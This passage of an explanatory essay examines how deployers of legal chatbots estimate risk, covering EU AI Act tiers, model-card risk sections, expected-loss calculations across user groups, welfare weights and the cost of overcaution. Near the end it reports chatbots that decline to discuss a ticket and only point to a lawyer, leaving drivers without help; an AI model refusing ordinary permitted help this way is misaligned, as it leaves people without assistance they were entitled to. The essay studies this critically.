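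FRA finished the interviews in early 2025, before the high-risk duties applied, and didn't cover courts, but the pattern could easily occur there. A court might confirm that its deadline chatbot stores no names and gets 98% of dates right, and sincerely believe it had assessed the risk, even though neither check shows what happens to people who get a wrong date.

### What developers write down

Deployers often build on a model that someone else made. If they looked to its developer for a list of risks, they would usually find very little. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) draws on 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model card is a document that describes a model and its limits. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer had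 left the template's default text in place.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract the risks from the remaining cards and sort them into seven categories. People checked samples of its work and agreed with 90% of the extractions and 84% of the categories. The researchers then did the same sorting for 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI.

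| Category | Share of risks developers listed | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults in the model, while the incidents more often involved how people used it. The largest gap is in malicious use, such as fraud, which has little to do with parking tickets. Overreliance, such as a driver trusting a wrong date, is more relevant, but developers rarely listed it and it was also rare among the incidents.

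That low figure is not very reassuring, because the database includes only harms that somebody noticed, traced to AI and reported. A driver who pays a late fee after relying on a chatbot's answer won't make the news.

The study is good evidence that developers document risks poorly, but weaker evidence that they underestimate them. It compares how often each kind of risk or incident appears, not how severe the harm was. The counts include repeated text, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so a few widely copied cards strongly affect the results. The two categories developers listed most also account for about half of the incidents, so their concerns were reasonable.

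### Warnings and human reviewers

Many of the model cards contain warnings, including that a model shouldn't serve "as a substitute for professional legal advice". Deployers add warnings too, as New York City did with its MyCity chatbot.

A warning reduces the stakes only if it changes what people do. A driver who reads it the evening before a deadline may have no professional to ask. If the driver relies on the answer anyway and misses the deadline, the warning may help the deployer in a later dispute, but the driver still owes the late fee.

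It is less clear that warnings lead deployers to choose a lower tier. One person told FRA that a system wasn't high-risk because the organization's safeguards ruled out any risk. That is the same kind of reasoning, but FRA doesn't say whether the safeguards included a disclaimer.

There is better evidence that people count on human review. Several of FRA's interviewees thought their systems might not be high-risk because staff made the final decision and could override the AI. Someone working on a social insurance system was less sure, since a caseworker might accept whatever the AI suggested and "just" press the button.

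Human review didn't stop New York's mistaken bus-camera tickets, and a chatbot on a court's website usually has no reviewer at all.

### Who gains from a low rating

The Dutch auditors concluded that organizations have an incentive to classify their systems as minimal risk because that rating carries fewer requirements. In their slides, they were more cautious, writing that this "might be" the case. Neither document identifies an organization that lowered a rating for this reason.

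The savings from a low-risk classification can be large. Researchers for the European Commission estimated in 2021 that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply with the AI Act, according to appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* A small company that sells help with parking tickets would find that cost hard to ignore.

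US federal agencies also have less to report if they avoid classifying an AI use as high-impact. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually, but for some common commercial software, they only have to certify that they use it.

In the 2025 federal inventory, agencies labeled 445 systems high-impact and another 110 presumed high-impact but not actually so, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Agencies therefore removed about a fifth of these 555 systems from the high-impact category. All of those decisions may have been correct. FedScoop reports that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses, though they also do very different work.

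Not everyone acts on this incentive. Some of the people FRA interviewed called their own systems high-risk. Two of them were developing software to transcribe and summarize conversations with benefit applicants, and could have described it as clerical work.

Deployers also rarely pay the later costs of errors. In the invented example at the start, 20 wrong dates cost drivers $40,900. The city pays none of that and collects at least $900 in late fees. If better testing cost the city $10,000 and prevented all 20 errors, it would save drivers $40,900, but the city would only lose money.

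This standard economic reasoning may be correct, but no evidence shows that deployers rate risks higher when they have to pay for the harm. Alaska's court system is a partial counterexample, since it held its probate chatbot to a higher standard out of concern for users.

### The same system in different tiers

A deployer that wants a low rating can get one more easily if the right rating is disputed. In some of FRA's interviews, people describing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. They differed in how well they knew the system and the law, which may explain part of the disagreement.

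Specialists disagree too. For *ExploreGen* (2024), three compliance experts rated the riskiness of a set of AI uses. Their agreement scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experts could see labels the researchers provided and may have defaulted to them, so they might have agreed even less without the labels.

Company staff find it hard to classify AI systems under the AI Act, even with help. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large international company an online tool for the task. Researchers watched 11 of them and saw misunderstandings that led to wrong classifications. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Only six opened the contact details for an expert. The study doesn't give an error rate, and the participants mostly couldn't check each other's answers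 because they classified their own systems.

An early study of more than 100 company systems, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), found even more uncertainty, classifying 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. It used drafts of the Act from before lawmakers added the Article 6(3) filter. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, some cases were unclear simply because the researchers had too little information.

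The newer study from the appliedAI Institute covers 628 German startups under the final law. It left 69 of them, or 11%, unclassified, partly because the tier depended on where customers would use the product. The lower share doesn't prove the law has become clearer, since the two studies examined different kinds of companies and products.

Of the startups the institute could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. The institute contrasts this with the Commission's forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the forecast could still be right, because the startups had about four uses each and the institute counted only each startup's riskiest use. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one high-risk use.

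The startup study also gives some evidence that mistakes don't always lower the rating. The institute had five AI models vote on each classification, and experts then reviewed the result. The experts decided that the models had put 49 low-risk startups in the high-risk tier but had never rated a high-risk startup too low. The experts saw the models' answers before deciding, so they may have missed some errors. Still, uncertainty alone doesn't explain why deployers would underestimate the stakes. It probably matters most when they also have something to gain from a low rating.

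### The first harm, the average user and the small sum

A deployer can use the EU's test correctly and still underestimate the stakes. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the test into a series of questions, none of which is about what a user could lose if the system fails.

Some deployers therefore probably consider only the first harm, but they may just be following the rules. The Commission acknowledges later harm from transcription software, and RAND acknowledges it from court reminders, which it gives a low rating, but neither changes its classification. Deployers who copy these ratings can end up with the same problem without making a mistake of their own.

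Deployers can also adopt the EU AI Act's assumption of an average user. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's tiers rest on an abstract risk assessment by lawmakers and the Commission. An assessment at that level can't account for one driver's old fines or another's commercial license. It is unknown whether deployers later ask about such users themselves.

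There is little evidence that deployers judge the stakes by the size of the fine. Written risk classification schemes mostly sort AI by task, not by the money at stake. A city official might still see a $50 ticket as low-stakes, but that is a guess.

Ordinary people don't necessarily see the line the law draws between tasks. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans whether the benefits of two legal uses of AI outweighed the risks. One was advising people in a dispute, which the researchers class as not high-risk. The other was settling the dispute without a human judge, which they class as high-risk. The average answers were almost identical, at 3.29 and 3.28 out of 5, though people may have seen one use as both riskier and more beneficial.

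### Complaints that never arrive

User complaints may not correct a deployer's bad estimate, because the people with the largest losses may be the least likely to complain. In the invented example, suppose half of the 18 people who paid a $50 late fee write to the city. The two who lost their licenses and jobs don't write, because they have more urgent problems or don't realize that the chatbot caused their losses. The city receives nine complaints, all about the $50 fee, and concludes that its original estimate was right.

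George Han's trouble contesting his bus-lane tickets makes this inference plausible. Someone with less time or less English might have paid the first ticket and never complained.

Official complaint systems can fail as well. In December 2025, a state audit found New York City's enforcement of its law on AI in hiring "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A low number of complaints under such a system wouldn't show that few people had been harmed. The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), so an agency that doesn't recognize a tool as AI may never list it.

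### Is the problem peculiar to law?

The same reasoning appears outside the courts. The provider of a system that assesses young children's reading told FRA that the system performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger one. Even if that may be true of the software, a wrong score could affect what help a child gets, depending on how the school uses the score.

FRA gives the more serious example of software that analyzes an asylum applicant's speech to help establish their country of origin. This software might count as merely preparatory, but if it gets the country wrong and no official corrects the error, the applicant could lose their claim to asylum.

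These examples show that people in other fields also judge AI by its task and overlook what happens next. They don't show that the reading or language software has hurt anyone, so they are better evidence for the explanation than for any estimate of the damage.

### The objection from hindsight

The known failures may make deployers look more careless than they were. Reporters don't write about a reminder system that has sent the right dates for six years. If 1,000 organizations rated a use low-risk and ten of those uses did serious harm, reporters would cover only the ten. A low rating is a prediction that serious harm is unlikely, and one bad outcome doesn't prove it wrong, as one wet day doesn't disprove a forecast of a 10% chance of rain.

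Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Dutch audit office, pointed out that many of the government's systems had few risks and were already making the government more efficient. His point is a strong objection to judging deployers by the cases of DoNotPay, MyCity and the bus cameras.

The objection is weaker against the evidence on court dates and fines, because the Santa Clara trial and the Florida study of speeding tickets included people whether or not anything went wrong for them.

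Deployers could also have known about many of the consequences in advance, because California's rules on late fees, suspensions and warrants were public before courts had chatbots. But the government's 2025 action against foreign students was very hard to foresee.

People looking back also miss any failure that nobody traced to AI. The published cases could therefore understate how often low-risk uses go wrong, or overstate it because harmless uses get no attention.

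To find out, researchers would need to list every use that a group of organizations rated low-risk on a given date, then follow the users for several years. The AI Incident Database can't provide such a list because it leaves out systems that caused no incident. The Dutch government's public register of algorithms might have been a starting point, but the 70 organizations had entered only 5% of their AI systems in it.

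## How can stakes be estimated when users differ?

A deployer can estimate the expected loss for each group of users separately, add the results, and subtract what the same people would have lost without the AI system. The hard parts are finding the probabilities and deciding whether a benefit to many users can make up for a larger loss to a few.

### The loss from one missed deadline

For a group of similar users, the expected loss is:

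number of users × chance of a missed deadline × loss per missed deadline

The loss per missed deadline is the immediate cost, such as a late fee, plus the cost of each later event multiplied by the chance that it follows. The deployer does the calculation once with the tool and once without it. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the harm the tool adds or, if negative, prevents.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar formula for AI systems in general. It multiplies the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the severity of that harm. For a deadline chatbot, this separates how often it gives a wrong date from how often a wrong date makes someone miss the deadline. A link to the court's page might reduce the second without changing the first. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

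Both formulas leave out the harm from correct answers, such as one that tells a truck driver with an earlier conviction how to pay on time. Srivastava calculates this harm separately, because a system that works as intended has no failure rate to multiply.

### An invented example with two groups

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot that gives deadlines for tickets. A missed deadline would cost any of them $300, but 1,000 of them would also face a 30% chance of losing another $12,000, perhaps because they have old debts or drive for a living. For those 1,000, the expected loss per missed deadline is $300 + 0.3 × $12,000, or $3,900.

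Each person has one deadline, and missing it does the same harm with or without the chatbot. Without the chatbot, 10% of people in each group miss their deadline. With it, 7% of the large group and 11% of the small group do.

| | Large group (9,000) | Small group (1,000) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines without the tool | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed deadlines with the tool | 630 | 110 | 740 |
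| Loss without the tool | $270,000 | $390,000 | $660,000 |
| Loss with the tool | $189,000 | $429,000 | $618,000 |
| Change | −$81,000 | +$39,000 | −$42,000 |

The small group makes up a tenth of the users but bears 59% of the loss before the chatbot is introduced and 69% afterwards. The number of people who lose the extra $12,000 rises from 30 to 33.

A deployer that counted only missed deadlines would see them fall by 26%. If it assumed that each one cost $300, it would also report a 26% fall in losses, when the true fall is about 6%.

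### Could a tool help most users and harm a few?

No study has measured this pattern for legal deadlines, but research on other kinds of advice makes it plausible. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models. An AI judge rated each answer's safety, first without knowing who had asked and then with a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts and little support, the average rating dropped from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose.

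The profiles were hypothetical, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) found something similar in 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in four conversations that an AI judge had rated safe were rated unsafe once the judge was given what the user had revealed in earlier chats. Fitness advice moved from among the safest topics to among the riskiest when this information was included.

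Both studies relied on an AI judge's assessment of risk rather than evidence of actual harm. They also show that the same answer can be more dangerous for some people than for others, which has more to do with how much harm each error causes than with how often errors occur.

Some evidence suggests that the error rate depends on how fluently users write English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 models on writing tasks in more and less fluent English and found that the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers. If people with weaker English are overrepresented in the small group, its members could both get more wrong dates and lose more from each one. But a writing task is quite different from a question about a due date.

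The health study also shows why a deployer should count users as well as conversations. About one in five conversations were rated high-risk, but in every country more than half of users had received at least one high-risk answer. The same applies to tickets, since a driver on a payment plan may ask about many dates.

### What would have happened anyway?

The baseline can change the estimated harm as much as the error rate does. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) sets out the usual philosophical definition, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and argues that the comparison should be with a specific default. For a court's chatbot, the default might be the printed notice and a phone line, or ChatGPT if people would ask that instead. If the court's chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, it adds harm compared with a clerk who is wrong 1% of the time but prevents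 harm compared with a general chatbot that is wrong 8% of the time.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to judging public spending proposals, requires analysts to include "business as usual" among the options they compare. A deployer can measure this baseline by withholding the chatbot from a random half of its users for a while. If it instead compares people who chose to use the chatbot with people who didn't, it may mistake differences between the people for effects of the chatbot.

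Even a perfect trial wouldn't show which individuals the tool had harmed. In the small group, missed deadlines rise from 100 to 110. The chatbot may have misled ten people and changed nothing for the others, or it may have rescued all 100 who would have missed the deadline and misled 110 who would have met it. Both possibilities produce the same totals, and nobody can observe the same person with and without the tool. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes this problem for experts who use AI advice: unless analysts add assumptions, they can't use data on what the experts did to identify who would have done better without the advice.

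This matters if a court thinks misleading someone is worse than failing to help them. In the example, the chatbot causes between 10 and 740 people to miss deadlines they would otherwise have met.

### Should the total decide?

The most common rule is to choose the option with the lowest total loss. In the example, that is the chatbot, which saves $42,000.

There is a good case for this rule. It counts every dollar of loss equally, whoever bears it, and doesn't depend on how the deployer divides people into groups. If a court makes many such decisions, and different people lose each time, most people will probably gain more than they lose over the years.

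That last argument fails if the same people keep losing. Someone with old debts and a suspended license is likely to be in the small group that loses from the next tool too. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) raises a related objection: we would judge a policy that harmed 1,000 people quite differently if they all came from one identifiable population, such as poor African Americans, than if they had been affected at random. Adding up the harm gives the same total in both cases.

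Another objection is that adding up losses treats $300 as equally bad for everyone. This problem comes from measuring loss in dollars, and welfare weights, discussed below, are meant to correct it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A court could instead choose whichever option leaves the worst-off group with the smallest average loss. That group is the 1,000 users with the most at stake. The chatbot raises their average loss from $390 to $429, so a court following this rule would reject it.

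The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. People who didn't know which group they would be in might prefer the rule because it protects them from the worst position. It also helps prevent a tool from looking successful because most of its users had little to lose, as in the example.

But under this rule, everyone else's gains and losses don't count. Suppose a different chatbot cut the small group's rate of missed deadlines to 9% and raised the large group's to 12%. The court would adopt this chatbot because the worst-off group would be better off, even though the total loss would rise to $675,000.

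The result also depends on how the deployer draws the groups. If it checks 20 groups for which the tool makes no difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly worse off by luck. If it uses a few broad groups, it can miss the people the tool harms. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) illustrates this with software that predicts doses of a blood thinner. The software's errors for some combinations of age and race were quite different from what either characteristic alone would suggest. With traffic tickets, the people most at risk might be those who have both a commercial license and a conviction from two years ago.

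### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, doesn't require naming groups in advance. It is the average loss among the worst-hit share of cases, such as the worst 1%. A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at the edge of that share. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out that value at risk ignores how severe the losses are beyond the edge. In the example, the edge of the worst 1% is a $300 loss with or without the chatbot, so value at risk doesn't reflect any of the $12,300 losses.

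The average loss among the worst 1% does show the difference. Without the chatbot, the 100 people with the largest losses include 30 who lose $12,300 and 70 who lose $300, an average of $3,900. With it, 33 lose $12,300 and the average is $4,260, so the chatbot looks worse.

For the worst-off 10% of users, the chatbot looks better because the average loss falls from $660 to $618. This larger group includes everyone who lost anything, so the average also reflects the deadlines that the chatbot saved. The chatbot starts to look better when the group reaches 8.6% of users.

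Li and colleagues apply the measure to expected losses instead of actual ones. They rank people by the average loss among people with their characteristics, then find the group of a given size with the highest expected loss. In the example, the worst 10% is exactly the small group, so the average rises from $390 to $429. By this measure, the chatbot looks worse for any share up to about 53% of users.

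The version based on actual losses shows how many people end up badly off, including any unlucky members of the large group. A deployer can use the version based on expected losses to identify who was at risk beforehand, but only if it knows which user characteristics affect the risk.

When the share is 100% of users, the measure is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks, the measure approaches the single worst case. Being able to choose the share is useful, but it also lets a deployer pick one that produces the answer it wants. Li and colleagues suggest basing the share on the smallest group that needs protection. If that is hard to decide, the deployer can set the highest average loss it would accept and find how small a group can be before its average loss exceeds that limit.

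Groups smaller than about 52% of users with the chatbot, or 51% without it, could lose more than the limit of $100 per user on average. The chatbot makes the small group's position slightly worse, but these users already risked large losses without it.

When calculated from actual losses, the measure also can't show who bears them. It is "law-invariant", which, as *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) explains, means that it depends only on the overall distribution of welfare, not on the distribution within any particular subgroup. If a chatbot prevented 30 large losses among English speakers and caused 30 equally large ones among Spanish speakers, the average of the worst 1% wouldn't change.

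### Giving more weight to poorer people's losses

A $300 fee does more damage to someone who earns $20,000 a year than to someone who earns $200,000. Welfare weights try to account for this. The UK government calculates a group's weight as:

(median income of the country ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so a $100 loss to that group counts as about $250. Both incomes are adjusted for household size.

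If the small group in the example has half the median income and the large group has the median, the weighted loss rises from about $1,230,000 to $1,245,000 when the court adopts the chatbot, even though the unweighted loss falls by $42,000. The UK guidance requires analysts to show both results so that the decision-maker can see the effect of the weights.

The exponent, 1.3 here, sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and experts disagree about it. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0 for a different purpose, comparing costs at different dates. With an exponent of 1.0, the small group's weight would be 2, and the chatbot would reduce the weighted loss by $3,000. Whether the court should adopt the chatbot would therefore depend on which of the two figures it used, and the same government uses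 both.

In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) concludes that there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people, so analysts have to choose weights by judgment. Counting every dollar equally is also a judgment, so the lack of an objective comparison is not a reason to leave out weights.

The United States briefly adopted a similar formula with an exponent of 1.4. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, calculated that it counted a dollar as $4.66 for a household with an income of $25,000 and as about 10 cents for one with $400,000. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights. The White House budget office withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final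 Circular A-4*.

Viscusi's strongest argument is that weights are a wasteful way to help poorer people. Under the US formula, the government could justify spending up to $116,400 to protect a $25,000 house, when the owner would rather have part of that money in cash. By the same argument, the court should adopt the chatbot and compensate the losers, because the large group gains $81,000 and the small group loses $39,000. But the court has no practical way to collect that money from the people who gained, and it may never learn who lost, so someone who has lost a job could be left without the compensation the argument relies on.

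Income is also a poor proxy for stakes. If the small group were truck drivers who earned 1.5 times the median, the UK formula would count their losses at 59% of the dollar amount, even though their jobs would depend on their licenses.

The weights are also more accurate for small changes in income than for large ones. With the same exponent of 1.3, losing $12,000 in one year from an income of $30,000 reduces a person's wellbeing by about 38% more than the weight implies, because each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

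### Four rules, different answers

The table applies the rules to the invented example.

| Rule | Without the tool | With the tool | Favors the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $660,000 | $618,000 | Yes |
| Average loss in the worst-off group | $390 | $429 | No |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | $3,900 | $4,260 | No |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | $660 | $618 | Yes |
| Weighted total, small group at half the median income, exponent 1.3 | $1,230,000 | $1,245,000 | No |

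No calculation can show which rule is right, because each rule reflects a different view about whose losses matter most. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) recommends that decision-makers state how much they value each outcome before looking for the best policy. A court following this advice would choose a rule before seeing its chatbot's results. Reporting the results under several rules also helps, because disagreement between them is a sign that the tool shifts harm from some users to others.

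The disagreement comes partly from having only two options. If the large group used the chatbot and the small group kept the old arrangement, the total loss would be $579,000, less than under either of those options, and the result would not be worse than having no chatbot under any rule. The court would first have to work out who belonged in the small group.

### Extending the sum to a longer chain

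The small group's 30% chance of losing $12,000 combines a chain of events into one step. The deployer can write out the steps by starting with the last event and working backward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missed deadline leads to a suspended license 60% of the time. The suspension costs $1,000, and half of those suspended lose a job, which costs $10,000.

- After a suspension, the expected loss is $1,000 + 0.5 × $10,000, or $6,000.
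- After a missed deadline, it is $300 + 0.6 × $6,000, or $3,900.

Each percentage is a transition probability, the chance that someone who has reached one event goes on to the next. The share of all drivers who lose their jobs would be much too low for the second step, because it includes drivers who never reached the earlier event.

Some chains also loop. A suspended driver may keep driving, get another ticket and have the license suspended again. If 20% of suspensions lead to another with the same costs, the expected loss after a suspension (L) is $6,000 + 0.2 × L, which makes L $7,500. The loss per missed deadline then rises from $3,900 to $4,800. For a chain with many events, the deployer writes one such equation for each event and solves them together.

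The UK government suggests drawing a decision tree when events follow in sequence and some steps are costly or impossible to reverse. A tree makes it easier to notice a missing branch, such as a warrant that leads to jail without any suspension. It also shows where a person could still stop the sequence, for instance by paying after the first late notice.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

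There are no reliable figures for several steps in the chain from a ticket to a lost job. A deployer can still work out how wrong its guesses would have to be to change the decision. In the UK guidance, the value at which the decision changes is called a switching value. The table gives the switching values for total loss in the two-group example, with one number changed at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the example | The tool raises total loss above |
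|---|---|---|
| Small group's missed deadlines with the tool | 11% | 12.1% |
| Chance that a missed deadline leads to the large loss | 30% | 65% |
| Size of the large loss | $12,000 | $26,000 |
| Small group's share of users | 10% | 18.75% |

The first row is the most worrying, because a small mistake about the error rate would reverse the result. The result would stay the same even if the chance of the large loss were twice as high as assumed. The last row shows why it matters whether the most exposed people are also the most likely to use a chatbot.

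Testing one assumption at a time can be falsely reassuring. If the chance of the large loss were 50% and its size $20,000, each would be below its switching value. But together they would raise the loss per missed deadline in the small group to $10,300, and the chatbot would add $22,000 to the total. A deployer should also test plausible combinations, especially of numbers that are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

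When the important group is small, a deployer may not be able to collect enough data to tell whether a chatbot helps or harms it. Suppose the deployer followed 1,000 users from this group with the chatbot and 1,000 without it, and 11% of those with it missed deadlines, compared with 10% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 1.7 percentage points fewer missed deadlines to 3.7 points more. That range includes a benefit to the small group, a modest harm, and a harm large enough to raise the total number of missed deadlines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the deployer would need about 14,700 people in each half of the trial.

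When evidence is limited, Srivastava proposes setting the highest acceptable error rate before testing and approving the system only if the upper end of the estimated range is below that limit. Otherwise, the system's safety remains unresolved. This prevents a deployer from treating a lack of data about truck drivers as evidence that the system is safe for them. However, a useful tool may be delayed for a long time until enough data exists about a rare group.

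Estimates of how often safeguards fail need the same caution. Suppose a late notice fails to reach 10% of drivers and a text reminder fails to reach 20%. If the failures are unrelated, both fail for 2% of drivers. But someone who has moved may well have changed phone numbers too, so both could fail for as many as 10%. A deployer that assumed 2% could underestimate the number of unprotected drivers fivefold.

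Expected losses are averages, so they also don't show how large the loss could be in a bad month. Suppose a faulty update gave 500 users, 50 of them from the small group, a date after the real deadline, and all 500 missed it. The loss would be $330,000, more than half of what all 10,000 users lose in the main example. Srivastava recommends working through at least one severe but plausible scenario like this for any system that could do serious harm. Even without knowing how likely the scenario is, the deployer can ask whether the court could find the affected drivers and correct their records.

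### The price of a night in jail

The calculations so far assume that every loss has a price. Late fees and lost wages have one, but time in jail doesn't, and the obvious ways to estimate one are poor. Using lost wages would value a day in jail at almost nothing for someone without a job. Asking people what they would pay to avoid jail gives higher figures for richer people, because they have more to spend.

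Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, avoided putting a dollar value on jail by asking people to compare it with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the researchers add that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and that this group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

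The survey asked about imagined choices, and the median doesn't show how much people differ. A single parent might consider one day in jail far worse than a burglary. Still, the survey is good evidence that a short stay in jail isn't a minor inconvenience, even when it costs the person little money.

The comparisons also show why adding up days in jail can mislead. By the median answers, 30 people who spend one day each in jail suffer the equivalent of 30 burglaries, while one person who spends 30 days there suffers the equivalent of one serious assault. A deployer should therefore record how many people go to jail and how long each stays, as well as the total number of days.

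Srivastava lists such harms separately instead of converting them into money. This avoids inventing a price, but someone still has to weigh the jail stays against the savings. The UK government suggests using a switching value here too. Suppose the chatbot in the main example saved $42,000 overall but also caused two more people to spend a day each in jail, a harm that the $12,000 loss didn't include. The savings would outweigh the harm only if the harm of a day in jail were valued at less than $21,000. The court would then have to decide whether it believed that and would be willing to tell the two people so.

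## What should deployers do, and what would too much caution cost?

A court that rejects a chatbot because its errors might send two people to jail also has to consider the people who will miss a deadline because they had nobody to ask. Their losses are harder to see, since an unreleased chatbot leaves no transcripts for reporters or auditors to check.

### The case for a low tier

Many people with a minor legal problem have no realistic way to get a lawyer. Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap*. The corporation, which Congress created to fund free legal aid, published the figure in 2022 in its latest survey.

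The Legal Services Corporation funds legal aid groups, which turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, according to its *LSC says $2 billion needed*. To qualify in 2026, a person living alone can earn at most $19,950 a year. The corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts the number turned away at close to two million. The corporation uses these figures to ask Congress for money, so they may be high, but even half that number would be a lot of people. The figures cover civil problems such as debt claims, not traffic crimes, though few drivers bring a lawyer to traffic court either.

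A chatbot that refuses to discuss a ticket and recommends a lawyer may leave the driver with no help. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 81% of responses suggested a lawyer or a legal-aid group. The attorneys who reviewed the transcripts liked the lists of resources, but a list doesn't help someone if every group on it has turned them away.

Utah provides some evidence on what happens when a state relaxes its rules. Since 2020, its regulatory sandbox has let approved providers offer legal services that the rules would otherwise forbid, including services from people who aren't lawyers. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that these providers had delivered 76,216 services and drawn 14 complaints by January 2024. Nine alleged a wrong legal result, a failure to use a legal right or an unnecessary purchase.

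The 14 complaints amount to one for every 5,444 services, or about 0.018%. The evaluation gives a rate below 0.01%, which doesn't match its own counts. Three audits also found no substantial harm. If the services had often done obvious damage, more people would probably have complained.

But complaint data can leave out the largest losses, and nobody systematically collects the same data for ordinary law firms. In addition, lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about 79% of the services, and the ten service areas in the evaluation don't include traffic. The low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that answers questions about traffic tickets on its own.

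The sandbox provides better evidence of the burdens of oversight. Providers complained of long waits for approval and unclear reporting requirements, and some dropped out partly because of costs and delays. *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, a summary by IAALS, the research institute that ran the study, warns that high entry costs and complexity may limit the program's reach. Utah largely based the sandbox on a model IAALS published, so the institute has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

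AI can also help legal-aid staff. In a field study by Chien and Kim, which Kieslich and colleagues summarize, legal-aid professionals got a month's access to generative AI. Of those who responded, 90% said they had become more productive, and 75% planned to keep using it. If they are right, the same staff could help some of the people they now turn away. But they judged their own productivity, and they could catch mistakes that a client would miss.

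People are already using AI without waiting for approval. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts, estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form show signs of AI drafting. Escher and colleagues cite it as evidence that people who draft court papers with AI get worse results. But the study cautions that it compares results only for finished cases, and many recent cases are still open.

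There is a good case for keeping tickets and filing deadlines in a low-risk tier. Heavy requirements would probably remove some cheap help, and people would take the same questions to a general chatbot that no court has tested. But deployers don't have to treat every user the same way. They can keep the general requirements light and add safeguards where a small error could become a large loss.

### Asking before answering

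The first safeguard is to ask about the facts that change the answer. For a traffic ticket, a court can list most of them in advance:

- Which county issued the ticket, and does it require a court appearance?
- Has the driver already missed a date, or do they owe money on an older ticket?
- Does the driver have a commercial license?
- Is the driver on probation?
- Is the driver a US citizen?

Current models rarely ask for missing facts unless instructed to. *LexPilot* gave three models descriptions of Chinese civil cases that lacked essential details. Only 4% to 7% of their responses mentioned that something was missing, while 34% to 41% simply predicted how the court would rule.

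The researchers then tested whether asking questions would help. Each model predicted the rulings in 432 real cases after a conversation in which the questions either drew out the missing facts or were about something else. The table shows how well the predictions agreed with the court, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | No questions | Badly aimed questions | Well-aimed questions | All key facts given |
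|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

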